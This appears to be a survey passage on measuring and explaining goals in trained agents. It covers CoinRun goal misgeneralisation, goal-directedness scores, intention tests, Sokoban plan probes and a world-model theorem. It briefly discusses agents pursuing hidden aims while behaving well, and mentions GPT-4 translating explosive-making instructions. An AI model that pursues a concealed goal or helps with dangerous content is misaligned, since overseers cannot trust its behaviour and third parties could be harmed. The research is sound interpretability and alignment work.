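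Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then gave most of them a second stage of training with another object. They tested each agent in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a single score for each agent and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. These predictions were right for 89.7% of the pairs they hadn't used to calculate the scores. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to choose between objects in this way.

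The preferences also depended on the agent's whole history. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
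| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross already has a value of 1 because of its shape, so "cross" and "black" need to gain only 0.5 each. "Red" keeps its value even though red objects no longer earn anything. The model predicts that this agent will pick a red ring over a black one about 62% of the time, so an explanation based on its latest reward would get this choice wrong.

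Brown and Young fitted the full model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, only to agents with one stage of training, and it then predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

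### How goal-directed is a mouse?

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else or may be lost. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of hypothesis predict the agent's path. One is that the agent is trying to reach some square, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. For artificial paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, they calculated a 99.99% probability that the agent was seeking a goal. The probability was about 7% for artificial paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route.

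MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behaviour points towards a goal. In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how a mouse that wants cheese would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect, assuming nothing else about it.
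2. Pick the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here that is a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Subtract the result for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. The measure allows for different levels of competence, so a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese can still count as partly goal-directed. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

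When an agent's goal is unknown, a program can search for the reward function that best predicts its behaviour, but that function does not necessarily describe the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this search on an agent crossing a windy grid to a goal area beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for the actual reward fell, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed higher. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so a reward for reaching only that part predicted its moves better than the actual reward did.

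MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the score depends on which variables the observer considers. Any agent that never acts randomly is perfectly directed towards performing its own actions, so the observer has to exclude those actions from the variables. The score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. For the CoinRun agent on its training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would score the same because they predict the same moves. Moving the coin would lower the score for "get the coin" but not for "reach the end".

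### If the outcome were already guaranteed

Unlike belief maps and policy graphs, the test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* can distinguish the taxi's aims from side effects such as using fuel. For each outcome, it checks whether another action would be just as good if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Suppose the taxi can either make the trip from the earlier example, worth 10 points, or end its shift immediately for 0. If it would receive the fare of 20 in either case, stopping would be worth 20, more than the trip, so earning the fare is an intended outcome of the trip. If it would use up the fuel in either case, stopping would still be worth 0, less than the trip, so using fuel is a side effect.

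Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 6, and gets three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. The donation is worth 12 − 6 = 6 to her. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but with any two guaranteed it would be worth 8. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make the alternative at least as good:

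expected value of the chosen policy ≤ expected value of the alternative, with the outcomes in the set fixed as the chosen policy would have produced them

Each of Alice's benefits belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which isn't in any of the sets because removing it would make no difference. The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

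This version of the test requires knowing the agent's beliefs and values. A second version only checks whether the agent changes its behaviour when someone fixes the outcome. The two versions are equivalent if the agent behaves optimally after every such intervention and switches policy only when switching earns strictly more.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies the behavioural version to CoinRun. The usual agent still ran to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with varied coin positions stopped going to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. However, putting the coin in front of the agent doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets it. To do that, the experimenter would have to award the 10 points whatever the agent did.

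A finished policy might not react if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, if a second taxi were certain to collect the passenger, the table-driven taxi would still drive there, because nothing in its state describes the second taxi. By the behavioural test, it never intended to deliver the passenger. Retraining it with the second taxi present might give a different answer, but that answer would be about the learning method, not the finished policy.

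Even when an agent reacts, the reason can be unclear. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence made it recognise the instructions as dangerous.

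### Plans inside a Sokoban player

These tests are easier to interpret if researchers can also look inside the agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays a version of Sokoban with four boxes to push onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network had learned through 250 million steps of play, without a model of the game or a built-in planner. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

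Bush and colleagues suspected that the network stored, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. To check, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of their inputs. A probe given only the network's 32 internal numbers for a square predicted these events far better than one given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

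The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

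A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. They added the probe's learned pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

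| Layer edited | Agent's route: learned pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself. An explanation such as "it is going this way to push that box to the target on the left" could therefore pass the test of causal role for this agent. The table-driven taxi has no stored route to edit, so no such explanation could pass the test for it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism of a Sokoban network in more detail.

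The edits changed the agent's route but not its aim of getting the boxes onto the targets. Finding out what the plans are for would require separating the targets from whatever usually comes with them, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. Sokoban also suits this kind of network because the network has a position for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

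### Mistakes on the agent's own map

Knowing what an agent represents can change how we judge its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from a language model as it crossed a grid, and compared its moves with the best moves on both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of its mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

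This is plausible, but some agreement would happen by chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The real grid also predicted the moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did, so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of what the model uses.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the map in the form the probe found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where they had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before it outputs its answer. Replacing all the activity where the model processes the grid is close to giving it a different grid.

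The model behaved much like the agent that collected too many keys. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze that had no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games.

Researchers have also found traces of subgoals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports on a network that learned to predict the behaviour of goal-seeking agents without being told their subgoals. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time from the network's early layers and about 50% of the time from its middle layers onwards. Even with the later layers, an explanation that repeated the probe's answer would name the wrong subgoal about half the time.

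### What a capable agent has to encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have learned how their environment works, whatever their internal design. The theorem applies to agents that accept a goal as input, including goals with several steps, such as "go to the station, then to the airport". It assumes that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the environment is finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by fixed rules, and that every state can be reached from every other.

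Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P′ whose error is limited:

|P′ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. If the agent is perfect at goals of up to 201 steps, the estimate is within 0.05. If it succeeds only half as often as possible at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.14.

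The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two possibilities. For example, suppose we want to know how often a robot slips on a patch of ice. We ask it to cross 100 times, and to commit in advance to slipping either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A capable robot commits to the option that is more likely to succeed. Repeating this with thresholds other than 30 shows where its choice changes, which gives the approximate probability of slipping.

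In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) extends the theory to agents that are better at some goals than others, by checking each transition between states separately.

The theorem doesn't apply to most of the agents in this field. The taxi and the CoinRun agent, for example, can't accept new goals of this kind. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action don't need such knowledge. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

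A variation on the theorem could be more useful for explanation. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be wrong, the same questions reveal that model instead of the true environment. For example, if a taxi could accept arbitrary goals but had an old map, its choices might reveal that the map shows an open road where there is now a wall, which would explain its mistake in a way that a rollout could not.

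### When is it right to speak of goals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues based their measure on this idea. They give a score of 0 to a policy that acts completely at random, because a goal does not help to predict random behaviour. This answers the objection that goals are too easy to ascribe, which arises because one can assign a set of beliefs and desires even to a random policy, as Richens and colleagues point out.

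The CoinRun agent is a harder case, because the wrong goal predicted its behaviour perfectly throughout training. A defender of Dennett's view can answer that a goal must also predict behaviour in new situations. "Get the coin" fails as soon as the coin moves, and "go to the wall" fails when the wall becomes permeable. On this view, the explanation seemed right only because nobody had tested it widely enough. An agent observed only in training might then have no single correct goal description, which seems right if several fit equally well.

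Others agree with Hubinger and colleagues that behaviour can't show whether an ascribed goal is the one the policy learned, and hold that something inside the agent must correspond to the goal. Arghal and colleagues argue that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability, or behave well in pursuit of a hidden aim. The Sokoban experiments show that this view can be tested in practice.

It is hard to decide which internal state counts as the goal. The CoinRun critic assigned its highest value to the wall, but the actor ran past it. One could count a state as the goal only if changing it also changes the behaviour in the expected way, which would rule out the critic during play. Even then, it may be unclear what the state refers to. In the maze agent, the same stored pattern could mean "door" or "red". Abel and Ho therefore recommend separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning.

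A third view is that we should describe an agent's mechanisms rather than ascribe goals to it. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. This caution would have helped with the taxi, because someone who hears that it is trying to reach its passenger will expect it to find a way around a new wall, while someone who hears that "North has the highest value in this square" will not.

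A description without goals needn't list every number in a network, though the usual complaint is that such descriptions are useless for large networks. A list of the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in each agent that Brown and Young trained would help nobody predict which object the agent will choose, and MacDermott and colleagues considered the study of networks' internal mechanisms to be in its infancy in 2024. But the short description "it runs right" predicted what the CoinRun agent would do at the permeable wall, while "it wants the coin" did not. However, the agent also gets past enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen and then continues to the right, and a description that covers all of that is hard to distinguish from a goal.
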